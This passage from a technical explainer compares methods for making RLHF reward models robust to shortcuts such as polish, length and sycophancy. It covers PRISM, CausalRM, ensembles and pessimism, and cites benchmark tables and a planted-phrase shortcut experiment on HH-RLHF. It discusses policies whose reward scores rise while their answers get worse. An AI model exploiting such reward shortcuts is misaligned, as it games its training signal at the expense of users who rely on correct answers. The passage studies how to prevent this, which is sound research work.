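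The model scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a standard reward model of the same size, built by the project that assembled the training data. Policies trained with PRISM also won more often on AlpacaEval 2 than those trained with RRM, ODIN or an ordinary reward model.

On *RM-Bench*, the results are mixed:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Llama-3.1-8B) | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% |
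| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |

PRISM has the best average in the comparison by Ye and colleagues, but on the Hard pairs it still picks the elaborate wrong answer more often than the plain correct one. By the same rough calculation as before, correctness shifts its score gap by 0.62 standard deviations and style by 0.70, compared with 0.57 and 0.66 for Skywork. PRISM therefore seems to outperform Skywork because it recognises correct answers better, not because it relies less on style.

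This is surprising, because Ye and colleagues also found that PRISM's scores on *RM-Bench* had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. One possible explanation is that they calculated the correlation across prompts. A reward model could then cancel the correlation by giving lower scores to answers to prompts that tend to receive long answers, while still rewarding the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

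Removing a correlation can also overcorrect, because when good answers tend to be polished, even a reward that ignores polish will correlate with it. Suppose that accuracy and polish correlate at 0.6 in a developer's unlabelled responses, and the developer requires a score that fits the comparisons but does not correlate with polish. The only such score gives accuracy a weight of 2.5 and polish a weight of −1.5, which puts the plain true answer ahead by 4 instead of 1.5.

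### Splitting the representation without naming shortcuts

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid the list of shortcuts. Their method, CausalRM, splits the language model's internal representation of a response into a "causal" part with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part with 512:

- The reward head receives only the causal part, and a penalty limits how much information that part can carry.
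- A second head tries to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part. As in the adversarial multihead model, training reverses its corrections, which here pushes information about preferences out of the non-causal part.
- A third component reconstructs the original representation from both parts, which discourages the model from simply discarding information.

The researchers tested how well the method resists a planted shortcut. They added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in HH-RLHF, then tested on pairs where the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected responses.

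| Reward model | Accuracy after training on altered data | Change from training on the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| Single compressed representation (InfoRM) | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
| ODIN | 66.7% | not reported |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

On mathematics problems, CausalRM's scores for correct solutions also varied less with length than ODIN's, even though ODIN specifically targets length. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with CausalRM solved 74.0% of problems like those in training, compared with 67.8% with a standard reward model and 72.5% with the best alternative.

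It is not obvious why the method resists the planted phrase. When only one response in an altered pair has the phrase, that response is the chosen one 94% of the time. The phrase therefore strongly predicts preferences, so the second head should push it out of the non-causal part, leaving it available to the reward head. The limit on the causal part may explain the result, since accuracy fell to 46.0% when Yang and colleagues removed the limits on both parts.

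The planted phrase also varied separately from quality. In about 32% of training pairs, either both responses had the phrase or neither did, and in another 4% only the rejected response had it. The experiment shows that CausalRM makes good use of such pairs, but it does not test what happens without them. In the running example, polish predicts preference as well as accuracy does, so the second head would push both out of the non-causal part, and the limit on the causal part would favour whichever is easier to encode.

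### Two worlds with the same comparisons

No reward model architecture can recover a comparison missing from the training data. The training comparisons would be the same if people valued polish at 1.25 and accuracy at −0.25, so any training method, given the same starting model and settings, would produce the same reward model in both cases.

But the correct gap between the plain true answer and the polished false one is −1.5 in that world and 1.5 in ours, so any gap the reward model predicts is wrong by at least 1.5 in one of them. A method can do well in our world only by using something that distinguishes the two worlds, such as a named shortcut or a base model whose features happen to favour accuracy. The results of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar fit this argument, since their adversarial model lost its advantage on mismatched comparisons when the training data contained no such comparisons.

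### Choosing among the methods

The methods need different things from the developer:

| Method | What has to be right | Plain true against polished false in the running example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | The set of plausible weights includes the true ones | No exchange in either direction | Blocks good exchanges and keeps old errors |
| Ensemble | Members differ wherever the comparisons leave a gap open | Unanimously wrong, or in disagreement, depending on the starting weights | Members share a mistake |
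| Separate scores | The stated weights, and a score for each attribute that ignores the others | Wrong by the same amount as a single model, even with the true weights | Each score follows both attributes |
| Named shortcuts | The list is complete and contains nothing that people value | Correct winner with a gap of 1.0, if the developer fixes the weight on polish at zero | Misses a shortcut or penalises a real quality |
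| Factored representation | The model's features separate quality from shortcuts | Depends on the base model and the penalties | Treats a shortcut as a cause |

These methods can't be ranked from published results, because the researchers used different base models, data and tests. Ensembles have the most direct evidence, both that they help and that their members can fail in the same way, but the main experiments used small models from 2023. PRISM and CausalRM have more recent results, and both improve average accuracy by a few points.

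A pessimistic developer who considers too many weights plausible will get a policy that improves less than it could. If a developer instead states the wrong exchange rate or leaves out an attribute that people value, optimisation can make the policy worse even as its scores rise.
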